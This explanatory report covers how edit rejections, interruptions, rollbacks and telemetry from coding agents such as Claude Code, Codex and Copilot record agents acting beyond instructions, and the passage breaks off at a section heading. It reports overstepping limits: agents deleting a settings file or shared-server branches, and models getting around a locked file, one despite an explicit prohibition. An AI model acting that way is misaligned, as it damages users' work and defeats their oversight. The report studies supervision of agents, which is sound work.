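# What edit rejections, interruptions and rollbacks show about coding agents that act beyond their instructions

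## How an interactive coding agent works with its user and what it records

An interactive coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files and runs commands in a person's editor or terminal while the person can step in. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the GitHub Copilot agent in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). A developer types a request in ordinary language, the agent carries it out on the developer's machine, and the developer watches, approves, declines, stops or undoes the work. The software can log these responses, so the logs mix reactions to an agent going beyond its instructions with reactions to bad code.

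The language model inside such an agent only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model tools and carries out the actions it requests. Each action, such as reading a file, editing it or running a shell command, is a tool call. The harness returns the result of each call to the model. Anthropic's *Agent loop* explains that the model then either requests more calls or returns its final answer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again, without further input from the user. Everything the agent does from a user message until it stops is a turn.

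An agent can make many tool calls in a single turn. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The sessions contain more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, an average of almost nine calls per prompt. More than 45% of the calls ran shell commands, which include anything the developer could type at a command line, from listing files to deleting them.

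Developers usually track changes to a project with a version control program such as Git. A diff is a line-by-line comparison of two versions of the files, and a hunk is one contiguous block of changed lines within a proposed edit. A commit is a set of changes saved to the project's history. In a pull request, a developer asks the project's maintainers to merge one or more commits into the shared version, and colleagues read the diff and comment on it before the merge. Files can change many times between two commits, and Git keeps no history of the versions in between.

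### Where a person can respond

The user's earliest chance to intervene is before an action runs. The harness may show a permission prompt, where the user allows or refuses one tool call. Some agents can also present a whole plan for approval before they edit anything.

A user can interrupt an agent, which means stopping it before it has finished its turn. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for a new instruction. The user can also type a correction without stopping the agent. According to Anthropic, the agent then reads the message as soon as the current tool calls finish and adjusts within the same turn. Pushback is a message that corrects or rejects what the agent has done, or reports a failure in it, whether the user sends it during the turn or afterward.

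Once an edit is on disk, the user can reverse that edit alone or return to a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the files and sometimes of the conversation. Returning to a checkpoint is called a restore, and it discards the changes made since the checkpoint was saved.

The user decides which changes to commit to the project's history. At this point, they can drop agent-written code without pressing a reject button, by deleting the lines, rewriting them or leaving the file out of the commit.

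All of these responses come before the pull request, so a colleague who reads only the pull request doesn't see them. But for cloud sessions, where the agent runs on a vendor's servers, Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* directs VS Code users to the pull request's diff, and a person may well first see the code there.

### Ask first or apply first

There are two basic designs for showing users an agent's work. Terminal agents have typically asked before acting. The harness shows the proposed edit or command and waits for the user's answer, and if the user refuses an edit, the file doesn't change. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's Manual mode handles most file edits, shell commands and network requests this way.

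Editors often apply an agent's changes before the user approves them. When Copilot edits a file in VS Code, the change normally goes straight to disk, and the editor highlights it with a Keep and an Undo button. The user can keep or undo one change, all the changes in a file, or everything pending. If the user runs the program or its tests before deciding, they run the agent's version. Keep only clears the pending mark, without committing anything, and Undo reverts the text without changing the conversation. Microsoft's *Copilot agent mode* describes the same choice for each chunk of a change in Visual Studio, a separate editor.

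The apply-first design can leave some changes out of the user's review. Microsoft warns that VS Code's list of pending edits covers only changes the agent makes through its editing tools. If the agent alters a file by running a script or a shell command, no Keep or Undo button appears, and the user has to find the change some other way.

The distinction between terminal agents that ask before editing and editor agents that apply edits without asking has also weakened. By default, Codex edits files in the project folder and runs routine commands without asking, inside what OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes as a technical boundary on the files and network connections a command can reach. It asks when it needs to cross that boundary. VS Code can host Claude or Codex in place of Copilot, and the user then compares diffs but has no Keep or Undo buttons.

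Claude Code has moved furthest from asking for permission by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described asking as the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, 2026. Recent versions start in auto mode on every plan. In this mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place, except for ordinary edits inside the project folder, which need no approval from either. Users who keep the default settings therefore answer few permission prompts about edits, and object mostly by interrupting the agent, typing an objection, restoring an earlier state or declining to commit.

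### Permission modes in outline

A permission mode sets which actions the agent may take without asking the user. Vendors use different names for similar modes, and a mode called "Manual" does not necessarily prompt the user for every action. The comparison below covers the main modes described by Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

| Tool and mode | What runs without a question to the user |
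|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | File reads in the project folder, read-only commands, and whatever a saved rule allows |
| Claude Code, Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands inside the project folder |
| Claude Code, Plan | Reading and exploring; edits to source files normally wait until the user approves a plan |
| Claude Code, Auto (usual default) | Ordinary edits in the project folder, plus other actions that a rule or the classifier lets through |
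| Claude Code, Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |
| VS Code with Copilot, Manual (default) | Common read-only commands, and whatever a setting or saved approval allows |
| VS Code with Copilot, Assisted | Tool calls that a second model approves |
| VS Code with Copilot, Allow all | Every tool call |
| Codex, default permissions | Edits and routine commands inside the sandbox |
| Codex, full access | Everything |

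Saved rules apply across the modes. A user tired of approving the same command can choose to always allow it. In VS Code, that permission can cover any command that starts with the same words, so allowing `npm run build` also allows it with other arguments. Auto-approval means that a setting or rule allows an action without the user being asked. In the log, an auto-approved action can look much like one the user read and agreed to, unless the log also records how it was approved.

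### What the tools record

The two most important records are transcripts and saved copies of files. A transcript is the full record of a session, including its messages, tool calls and results. Claude Code writes one as a plain text file on the user's machine and uses it to resume or rewind sessions. It also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so that the file can be restored.

Telemetry consists of structured event records that the tool sends to a vendor or an employer, usually without the text of the session. Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry*, a guide to exporting such records from VS Code in a standard format, lists separate events for accepting or rejecting all of a file's edits and for doing so with a single hunk. These are decision events, which record an acceptance or rejection and, in some tools, how that decision was made. The export is off by default,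 and when enabled it still omits prompts, replies and the contents of tool calls unless someone turns those on as well. An employer who enables only the basic export can count rejected hunks but cannot read what the developer asked for.

That gap is why researchers value transcripts. The sessions that Baumann and colleagues gathered come from Entire, a logging tool that stores each transcript next to the project, links it to a commit, and records whether the human or the agent wrote each line of code. A researcher can therefore compare the request with what the agent did and with what the developer kept. The sample is narrow, however, because only early adopters working in public repositories chose to take part.

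### Unrequested actions and their neighbours

An unrequested action is something the agent did that the user's instructions neither asked for nor needed. Suppose a user asks for a spelling correction in a project's introduction page, and the agent makes it and then upgrades the project's build tool. The upgrade is unrequested. The user didn't ask the agent to open the page either, but that doesn't count as an unrequested action because the agent had to open it to make the correction.

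Researchers mostly call this behaviour overeagerness, but they define it slightly differently. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) counts actions that make sense for the goal but that the user never authorized, on harmless tasks that the agent could have completed without overstepping. The paper treats this as a problem of authorization, since an agent can complete a task competently and still do damage. In its opening example, three of four agents given the same prompt to tidy up destroyed an old settings file. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) use what a reasonable user would expect as the test, while Anthropic uses what the user would approve. Lim and Neo also distinguish overeagerness from sabotage, where a model works towards goals that diverge from the user's.

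An outsider has to guess what a user expected or approved of, but can compare a transcript with what the instructions asked for and what the task needed. This makes the narrower wording easier to apply to logs. It also covers many harmless extras, and a user may be happy with an unrequested action and keep it.

A constraint violation is an action that breaks a limit the user stated, such as adding a package after the user wrote "add no new packages". The action may also be unrequested, but is not always. If a user asks for a sorting function without recursion and the agent writes a recursive one, the agent has broken a stated limit while doing the task it was given.

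Lim and Neo show why the distinction matters. They cut real coding sessions partway through and had another model play the user from that point. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file that was locked against changes, and all three models sometimes got around the lock. When the researchers added an explicit prohibition to the project's standing instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. Two of the models therefore got around the lock only when nobody had told them not to.

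A bug is a fault in work the user did request. For example, the agent renames a function but misses one of the places that call it, and the program crashes. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* likewise separates incorrect output from misunderstood intent, though it counts both unwanted approaches and actions beyond the user's intention as misunderstood intent.

An agent misreads a request when it takes the instruction to mean something the user did not mean. For example, if a project has two functions called `load`, the agent might rename the one the user did not have in mind. Misreadings are the hardest related cases to distinguish from unrequested actions. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning perhaps only the copies on the user's own machine. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Anthropic classes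 this as overeagerness, but one could as easily say that the agent misread the word "branches". Questions raise the same difficulty. If a user asks why some code is slow and the agent rewrites it, Lim and Neo count the rewrite as overeager, but a more charitable reader would say that the agent took the question as a request. It is seldom possible to tell from a log which happened, so anyone who counts unrequested actions has to make a rule for such cases and state it.

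### An example session

The following session is invented. It takes place in an editor that applies edits first, in a project written in the programming language Python.

1. The user asks the agent to rename the function `load_user` to `fetch_user` throughout the project.
2. The agent searches the project and changes the name in four source files.
3. In the same turn, the agent edits a configuration file, raising a time limit, and then stops.
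4. The user looks through the rename and presses Keep (accepted).
5. The user presses Undo on the configuration edit (rejected).
6. The user sends a second message, asking the agent to check that nothing still calls the old name. The editor saves a checkpoint.
7. The agent runs `pip install` to add a testing library. A rule that the user saved weeks ago allows the command, and no prompt appears (auto-approved).
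8. The agent starts rewriting the project's tests to use the new library and changes two test files.
9. The user presses the stop button (interrupted).
10. The user returns to the checkpoint from step 6, and the two test files go back to their earlier text (restored).
11. The user commits the rename and opens a pull request.

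## Accepting and rejecting proposed edits and tool calls

In the example session, the user pressed Undo on an edit that had raised a time limit in a configuration file. A log of that click can record the time and the type of decision, but not why the user made it. Tools also count decisions differently. Claude Code logs one for each tool call, VS Code logs one for a file or a hunk, and Google's terminal agent, Gemini CLI, stores the decision with the outcome of the call. Two products can therefore report very different acceptance rates for the same behaviour.

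### What Claude Code records

Claude Code logs a `tool_decision` event whenever a person or a rule accepts or rejects a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the event records the time, the session, the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the decision (`accept` or `reject`), the source of the decision, and an identifier linking it to the user message that led to the call. An employer can turn on a setting that adds the command or file path, and so see what the user refused, but the event has no field for the reason.

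When an accepted call finishes, Claude Code writes a second event, `tool_result`. A rejected call never runs, so it has no `tool_result` event. An acceptance rate calculated from these events alone will therefore always be 100%.

The source field has six possible values. In an ordinary terminal session they mean the following.

| Source | What happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | A rule, a setting, the permission mode or an earlier grant for the session settled the matter without a question | Accept or reject |
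| `hook` | A hook, meaning a script that the user or employer attaches to the agent's tool calls, returned the decision | Accept or reject |
| `user_permanent` | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule | Accept |
| `user_temporary` | The user chose "Yes" for this call, or allowed file edits or reads for the rest of the session | Accept |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt without answering it | Reject |
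| `user_reject` | The user chose "No" | Reject |

Claude Code applies the `config` label when the agent reads a harmless file, when an employer's policy blocks a command, and when an edit goes through because of something the user clicked earlier. The event doesn't show which of these happened. Auto mode is a permission mode, so its decisions should also get this label, although Anthropic's list doesn't mention auto mode's classifier. A separate event records each change of permission mode, which helps analysts narrow down the cause.

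Some `config` rejections could be very useful for studying agents that overstep. If a deny rule stops a command, the agent has tried something that somebody had forbidden in advance, whether or not the agent knew about the rule. That is arguably better evidence of overstepping than a user's "No", which could mean many things. But Claude Code also uses `config` when a permission request fails for technical reasons, so a count of `config` rejections mixes blocked commands with software faults.

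The labels also change meaning when another program runs Claude Code. A developer can build the agent into an application with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software library, or start it from a script with the `-p` option. In a terminal session, only the user's own choice gets a `user_` label, and later calls covered by that choice get `config`. In an SDK or `-p` session, those later calls get the same label as the original choice, and a call that matches a deny rule in the user's personal settings also gets `user_reject`. An analyst therefore has to know how each session started to interpret the source field, but by default Claude Code leaves the attribute that records this out of its exports.

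Anthropic also provides a built-in counter for decisions about the agent's file-editing tools. According to the documentation, it counts the times a user accepts or rejects an edit, but its source field can also be `config` or `hook`, so the raw count includes automatic approvals as well as users' own decisions. The counter also misses edits the agent makes through shell commands, because Claude Code logs decisions about those under the shell tool.

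### How long a call waited

Claude Code's tracing feature, which is still in beta, can also time the wait for a permission decision. It divides each turn into timed steps called spans. The span for a tool call contains one span for the permission decision, named `blocked_on_user`, and another for running the tool. The `blocked_on_user` span records the length of the wait in milliseconds, the decision and its source.

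Very short waits are the easiest to interpret. Nobody can read a 200-line diff in 300 milliseconds, so an approval that fast probably comes from habit or from a decision the user had already made. A four-minute wait is much less informative, because the user may have studied the diff closely or stepped away. Despite its name, the `blocked_on_user` step can also have `hook` or `config` as its source, in which case the wait measures how long software took to run. Analysts studying people should drop those records first.

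### Files and hunks in VS Code

In addition to VS Code's file and hunk events, Microsoft lists an event for inline chat, where the user asks for a change at a particular place in the code. VS Code usually applies edits before the user reviews them, so the user may have run the tests with the edit applied. A Claude Code user who answers a permission prompt has only seen the proposal, so a rejection in VS Code can be based on better evidence about the code.

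The acceptance rate depends on whether it is calculated from hunks, files or logged events. Suppose an agent edits four files. The user accepts three of them whole, each with four hunks, and reviews the five hunks in the last file one at a time, keeping two and undoing three. The user has kept 14 of 17 hunks (82%), but only three of the four files in full (75%). If each click produces one event, the log contains five acceptances and three rejections, for an acceptance rate of 63%.

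Microsoft's general acceptance counter would give something like that last figure, because it adds up decisions about inline chat, files and hunks. One click on a large file counts as much as one click on a single line, so users who review hunk by hunk influence the total more than users who keep whole files. An analyst can avoid this by using the separate events to report files and hunks separately.

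A second counter covers whole files only and has three outcomes: accepted, rejected and saved. A user who saves a file hasn't necessarily judged the agent's edit, so anyone who calculates a rate from this counter has to decide how to treat saved files.

Hunk-level decisions make unrequested actions easier to spot. Suppose a user asks for a function to be renamed, and the agent also raises a time limit in the same file. In VS Code, the user can keep the rename and undo the other change, and the log will contain one acceptance and one rejection. If Claude Code proposes both changes in a single call, the user has to accept or refuse them together, so the log will count either the requested rename as rejected or the unrequested change as accepted.

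### Gemini CLI's four values

Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* lists four possible decisions for a tool call in Gemini CLI: `accept`, `reject`, `modify` and `auto_accept`. The decision appears in the same record as the call's duration and whether it succeeded. When Google (2025) added the user's decision to these logs, it noted that a user can reject a call that would have succeeded or accept one that fails. That note included only the first three values, and `auto_accept` came later.

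Gemini CLI's `auto_accept` value lets an analyst exclude automatic approvals from the count without checking a second field. Gemini CLI also attaches the current approval mode to every record. Its values are otherwise less detailed than Claude Code's, because they don't distinguish a rejection from a dismissed prompt, or permission for one call from lasting permission. Cline, another coding agent, also lets analysts exclude automatic approvals, by recording whether each tool call was auto-approved.

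The `modify` value covers cases that fall between accepting and rejecting. The record can include how many lines the model and the user each added and removed, so a researcher can tell a small correction from a rewrite. Claude Code has no equivalent. If a call's content changes at the permission step, the log still shows `accept`, and an analyst can find the change only by comparing the details of the decision and result events.

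Modified calls also make the acceptance rate ambiguous. If a user accepts six calls, modifies three and rejects one, the rate is 60% or 90%, depending on whether the analyst counts modified calls as accepted.

### One session, several acceptance rates

An acceptance rate is the number of accepted proposals divided by the number of proposals counted. The rate can vary widely depending on which proposals are counted. In a hypothetical session, Claude Code runs in a terminal in Manual mode and proposes 100 edits. The user rejects the first and accepts the second. At the third prompt, the user allows edits for the rest of the session, and the other 97 are applied without a prompt. The log contains one `user_reject`, two `user_temporary` and 97 `config` decisions.

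| What the analyst counts | Accepted | Counted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 99 | 100 | 99% |
| Edits put to the user | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Edits with a `user_` label, if the same session is a scripted run | 99 | 100 | 99% |
| Edits the user answered, if the user had dismissed the first prompt instead of choosing "No" | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Both figures are correct. The 99% is the share of the agent's proposed edits that went ahead, and the 67% is the share the user accepted when asked. The 67% rests on only three decisions, so one different click would have made it 33% or 100%. Neither figure measures the user's opinion of the other 97 edits.

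With the third click, the user approved one edit and also decided to stop answering questions about edits. Claude Code labels both this and a single-edit approval `user_temporary`, so the analyst can't tell them apart from the event alone.

Once a user turns off approval prompts, the acceptance rate over all edits rises with each new edit, because every one counts as accepted. If the user rejected one of the first three edits and then turned the prompts off, the rate after *n* edits is (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 67% after three edits, 90% after ten and 99% after 100, though the user decided nothing after the third. Longer sessions therefore make users look more satisfied. Counting every tool call inflates the rate further, because Claude Code lets the agent read files in the project without asking.

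Counting only the questions users are asked avoids that problem but introduces another. Users save rules that allow the commands they trust, so the remaining questions increasingly concern unfamiliar or risky commands. The share of rejections can then rise even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. In many auto mode sessions, the user makes no decision about an edit, so there is no rejection rate for edits to calculate.

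Combining sessions also requires choosing between pooling their edits and averaging their acceptance rates. Suppose a second developer answers all five prompts in a short session and rejects two. Pooling both developers' edits gives 102 acceptances out of 105, or 97%. Averaging the two sessions' rates, 99% and 60%, gives about 80%. The pooled rate is higher because 100 of the 105 edits come from the first developer, who stopped answering prompts.

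Acceptance rates suited older coding assistants better than they suit agents. GitHub launched Copilot in 2021 as an inline completion tool, which shows a short suggestion in gray text at the cursor before adding anything to the file. The developer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it, so the acceptance rate was easy to calculate and became a common way to judge these tools.

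Those older rates don't carry over to agents, because an agent often changes files without offering the user anything to accept. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* makes this point about Copilot's agent and includes a sample report in which the agent's edits account for 345 code generations, 2,342 added lines and zero acceptances. Dividing acceptances by generations would give a rate of 0% for code that is already in the files. Dividing added lines by suggested lines would also mislead, because GitHub leaves agent edits out of its count of suggested lines. The sample has 86 suggested lines and 2,347 added ones, which would give an acceptance rate of about 2,700%.

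### Changes in how the tools count

Even within one product, a rejection rate can change because the vendor changes how it logs events. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged permission requests that failed for technical reasons as `user_reject`, and did the same for interruptions during a pending request in scripted runs. Since that version, it has logged the failures as `config` and the interruptions as `user_abort`. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.216* (2026), an unofficial summary of the release, dates it to July 20, 2026, and reports that the version also began separating real denials from interrupted calls in transcripts' denial records.

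A drop in `user_reject` events in late July 2026 may therefore reflect new labels rather than a change in what users did. Anthropic's examples mostly involve scripted runs, so a company that uses Claude Code only in the terminal may notice little difference. Interruptions still count as rejections under their new label, so total rejections should be steadier than the `user_reject` count.

Logs from Claude Code versions before v2.1.161 may lack the first decisions of a session. Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.161* (2026) describes a fix for a bug that silently discarded events, including `tool_decision`, if they occurred before telemetry had started.

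Other changes affect how many rejections occur without a person refusing anything. Before a change on August 19, Claude Code recorded artificial denials before exiting when the operating system or another program told a scripted run to stop, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). On November 6, Anthropic added a setting that refuses any call that would otherwise wait for an answer and lets the agent continue its turn. A team that turns this on will see the same agent ask fewer questions and have more calls rejected.

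The list of actions that require approval keeps changing. In July 2026, Claude Code stopped automatically running certain commands for Docker, a tool that runs software in isolated containers, and began asking for approval first. In August, it added an option to its approval prompts for shell commands that lets the user approve the command and switch to auto mode with one keystroke.

GitHub's figures for Copilot CLI, the terminal version of Copilot, have a similar break. In July 2026, GitHub announced in *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* that newer versions no longer count the same edit twice, once as a suggestion and once as an accepted edit. For example, if users accept 60 of 100 suggested edits, counting each accepted edit twice in the total gives an acceptance rate of 60 out of 160, or 38%, instead of 60%.

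The correction applies from version 1.0.64. GitHub warns that its reports may slightly undercount generated code between versions 1.0.57 and 1.0.64, so a company whose developers update at different times will have figures from different counting methods for a while. Before version 1.0.57, the reports showed zero suggested lines for the terminal version, so suggested and accepted lines can't be compared.

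VS Code's records of edit decisions may also be inconsistent over time. LangChain's *trace with vscode copilot* notes that Copilot has run on a new harness by default since version 1.143. Comparing edit decisions across that version requires first checking that both harnesses log them the same way.

### Runs without a person

Claude Code can log a decision event without a person making the decision. An application that uses the Agent SDK starts Claude Code in the background, and according to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, such a run emits the same data as any other, including `tool_decision`. An unattended overnight job therefore produces acceptances, most of them presumably by rule. If a company pools these with its developers' sessions, its acceptance rate goes up even though no developer approved the background tool calls.

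A `user_` label in a scripted run also doesn't prove that a person answered. The application can supply its own function to handle permission requests, which might show the question to someone or compute the answer itself. None of the six sources is reserved for computed answers.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and exclude decisions that people made. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, logs `tool_decision` with the same six sources. According to Anthropic, its events carry the terminal type "non-interactive", even though people use Cowork directly. An analyst who removes all events with that label to exclude unattended jobs would lose those people's decisions.

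Unattended runs can also lose events. Claude Code sends event records in batches, every five seconds by default, and if something kills the process, the unsent records are lost. These losses are probably more common in runs that have gone wrong, because operators are most likely to kill those, and the missing records cover the last seconds before the kill.

### What a single rejection can mean

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to rename a function, the agent proposes an edit, and the log records that the developer rejected it. At least five different things could have happened.

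A rejection may mean that the code was wrong, which is what most people have in mind when they use rejections to judge quality.

A developer may reject a correct edit because it came too early. They might want to commit other work first, then accept an identical edit five minutes later. The log then contains one rejection and one acceptance, a 50% acceptance rate for an edit the developer wanted all along.

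The developer may have dismissed the prompt without answering it, perhaps to add a detail to the request or by pressing the wrong key. This still counts as a rejection. Claude Code labels it `user_abort`, which distinguishes it from a "No" but doesn't show why the developer closed the prompt.

Some developers prefer to type changes themselves. They may read the agent's proposal, find nothing wrong with it, and still reject it and write nearly the same lines by hand. The finished file could be the same as if they had accepted the proposal.

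Finally, the developer may have rejected the edit because they didn't ask for it, like the raised time limit in the example session. Only in this case did the agent act beyond its instructions. The log records it with the decision `reject` and the source `user_reject`, the same as for wrong code, code proposed too early and code the developer preferred to type themselves.

Researchers can sometimes use other records to tell these cases apart. The call's identifier also appears in the transcript, which shows the request, the proposed edit and whatever the developer wrote next. If the developer accepted an identical edit soon afterward, that suggests the first one came at a bad time, while typing similar lines by hand suggests they preferred to do the work themselves. Anthropic warns that the transcript format changes between versions, so software that matches these identifiers can stop working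 after an update.

Without the transcript, an employer has only hints about whether the agent went beyond its instructions. Recent versions of Claude Code can include a shell command's broad category, such as `package_manager`, in their traces without revealing the command. An employer could then learn that a developer had refused to let the agent run a package manager, a program that installs extra software, but would still need the text of the request to know whether the developer had asked for a new package.

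The tools are better at recording reasons when software makes the decision than when a person does. Since June 2026, Claude Code has added the reason to the transcript when auto mode denies a call. Gemini CLI's log of security verdicts has an optional field for a reason. Neither product's decision record has a field for the reason behind a person's answer. A short optional menu after a rejection, with choices such as "wrong", "not now" and "I didn't ask for this", would settle many of these cases. But it would add another question to a process that many users already try to shorten.

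Until something like that exists, the number of rejections can't tell us how many unrequested actions there were, or even set an upper or lower limit on them. Ten rejections in a week might all concern bugs, and the developer might have accepted a dozen unrequested changes in the same week.

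## Interrupting an agent while it works

In the example session, the user interrupted the agent while it was rewriting the project's tests. When a user rejects a tool call, the agent is already waiting because the harness has prompted the user for approval. Interrupting doesn't require a prompt, but the user has to be watching, see something they want to stop, and act before the turn ends.

Users often push back after the agent has finished its turn, when they can no longer interrupt it. The agent can also stop on its own to ask the user something, perhaps only because it needs a password.

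Interruptions and rejections can overlap. A Claude Code user who presses Escape while a permission prompt is open both stops the agent and leaves a tool call unapproved. Claude Code logs the dismissed prompt as a rejection, so an analyst working from telemetry will count a rejection where someone reading the transcript may count an interruption.

A user can also redirect the agent without stopping it, by sending a message such as "leave the configuration file alone". The message may change what the agent does next, but a count of interruptions won't include it. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, since version 2.1.275 pressing Ctrl+Enter has sent queued messages immediately instead of after the current tool calls. At first, this interrupted the turn. Since version 2.1.281, if the agent is running a shell command or other work that can move to the background, that work continues and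 the agent reads the message in the same turn. The same key press can therefore count as an interruption in one version but not in a later one.

### How interruptions appear in the logs

Claude Code marks an interruption in the transcript with the words "Request interrupted by user" and stores this marker among the user's messages. A script that counts user messages as prompts will therefore count the markers too, unless the analyst filters them out. Baumann and colleagues removed them before sorting the prompts in SWE-chat by topic. Some markers end with "for tool use", which probably means the user stopped the agent while a tool call was running or waiting for approval.

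| Event | What a Claude Code transcript contains |
|---|---|
| Interruption | An entry among the user's messages with the words "Request interrupted by user" |
| Rejected tool call | The requested call, followed by a denial in place of a normal result |
| Message sent during a turn | An entry recording a change to the message queue |
| Pushback after a turn | An ordinary user message, which someone has to read in order to classify |
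| Question from the agent | A call to the `AskUserQuestion` tool, followed by the user's answers |
| End of planning | A call to the `ExitPlanMode` tool, followed by the user's decision on the plan |

Two analysts could get different interruption rates from the same transcripts, depending on how they count messages that users send during the agent's turn. *Message Types in Claude Code Transcripts*, the documentation for an open-source program that turns transcripts into web pages, classes these messages as user interrupts. Anthropic describes them as queued "instead of interrupting the turn".

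Telemetry without a transcript can make interruptions harder to identify. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of companies' Claude Code telemetry, could not distinguish users who interrupted a run from those who supplied more context. *Interrupt Hooks in Codex CLI v0.150.0* (2026) describes a clearer signal in Codex, an event that occurs once whenever a user cancels the main agent's turn and is separate from the event for a turn that finishes normally. A company can attach a script to this event to count interruptions without storing conversations. The event doesn't cover cancelled subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task.

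### Experienced users interrupt more often

The largest study of interruptions is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on February 18, 2026. The company analyzed millions of interactions using a tool that kept its researchers from reading the underlying sessions. The results on users' level of experience cover interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after September 19, 2025.

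Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. The use of full auto-approval, where users approve no actions manually, also rose with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Anthropic attributes experienced users' more frequent interruptions to a change in how they supervise the agent. New users approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to stop the agent partway through. Experienced users let it run without approving each action and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. They may also have a better sense of when to step in. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are still monitoring the agent, and argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

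The explanation is plausible, and part of it follows from how the product works. A user who has turned off permission prompts can't reject a tool call when prompted, so some objections that would have been rejections become interruptions. Suppose a new user interrupts 5% of turns and rejects a tool call in another 6%, while an experienced user interrupts 9% and never sees a prompt. The new user objects more often, in 11% of turns. To find out whether experienced users object more overall, researchers would need rejection rates for the same people.

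The two trends are also measured separately, auto-approval as a share of sessions and interruption as a share of turns. They don't show whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt.

Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input. If they assign longer jobs, their interruption rate per turn could also be higher even if their rate per minute were the same, because longer turns leave more time to interrupt. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

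The most experienced users in the study used Claude Code unusually often. Someone who signed up on September 20 and reached 750 sessions by the day of publication had averaged about five sessions a day. People who tried Claude Code and gave up never reached the higher session counts. Part of the difference in interruption rates between new and experienced users could therefore come from different kinds of people being in each group, rather than from the same users changing over time. Anthropic thinks the rate may already be levelling off among the most experienced users, but the estimates for them are too uncertain to confirm it.

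Users may experience interruptions as more frequent than the rate per turn suggests, because a session usually has several turns. In a separate analysis of sessions from October to April, Anthropic found that a typical session had about four turns and that each prompt led to around ten actions. If interruptions were independent, a 5% rate per turn would mean that 19% of four-turn sessions had at least one, and a 9% rate would mean 31%. Even at 9% of turns, though, there is only about one interruption for every 110 actions.

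### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Anthropic's own staff seem at first to show the opposite trend. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled. Anthropic used Claude to judge how difficult each task was and whether it succeeded.

This measurement probably counts more than interruptions as interventions. At a rate of 9% of turns, 5.4 interruptions would take 60 turns, far more than a typical session has. The staff figures also follow one company over time, while the figures on experience compare users with different numbers of sessions. Staff could therefore have needed to step in less as the models and the product improved, even though experienced customers interrupted more than beginners did.

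Anthropic also found less human involvement in complex work outside Claude Code. Among its API customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

The auto-approval figures date from before auto mode became the usual default. Beginners now start out supervising the agent in a way that used to be more common among experienced users. If Anthropic's explanation is right, people who joined after the change should interrupt more in their first ten sessions than earlier beginners did.

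### Why users interrupt

To find out why people interrupt, Anthropic had Claude analyze a sample of 500,000 interruptions, each with the surrounding part of the session, and then grouped similar reasons. The researchers merged some closely related groups, edited the group names, and published five common reasons.

| Reason for the interruption | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
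| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to proceed independently | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing, deploying or committing | 7% |
| To change the requirements partway through the task | 5% |

None of these reasons is specific to unrequested actions, but that doesn't show such actions were rare. The reasons are grouped by what the user seemed to want, so an unrequested action could fit into several groups. If an agent starts upgrading a library and the user stops it to say "only fix the typo", that is a correction. If an agent reorganizes six files when the user asked for a change to one, that might count as "excessive", but so might a long-winded answer. A user who stops the agent to deploy the program themselves may have planned to do so anyway, or may have seen the agent starting a deployment that nobody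 had requested.

The five reasons also add up to only 68%. Anthropic states that the list isn't exhaustive, so nearly a third of interruptions had reasons it doesn't include. Unrequested actions could account for much of that remainder or almost none of it.

The table is weak evidence that most interruptions were not obvious cases of an agent doing something nobody wanted, since a group with a name to that effect would probably have appeared near the top. The last three groups, which make up 19% of interruptions, aren't complaints. In these, the user had enough help, wanted to take over or had a change of mind. Treating every interruption as a sign of overstepping would therefore count many that have nothing to do with it.

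A better test would use the same interruptions but check whether the agent's last few actions went beyond what the user had requested. Claude would then compare those actions with the request instead of inferring the user's motive. Anthropic has enough sessions to do this at scale, although its researchers couldn't read the disputed cases themselves under the study's privacy rules.

### Whether agents ask more often than users interrupt

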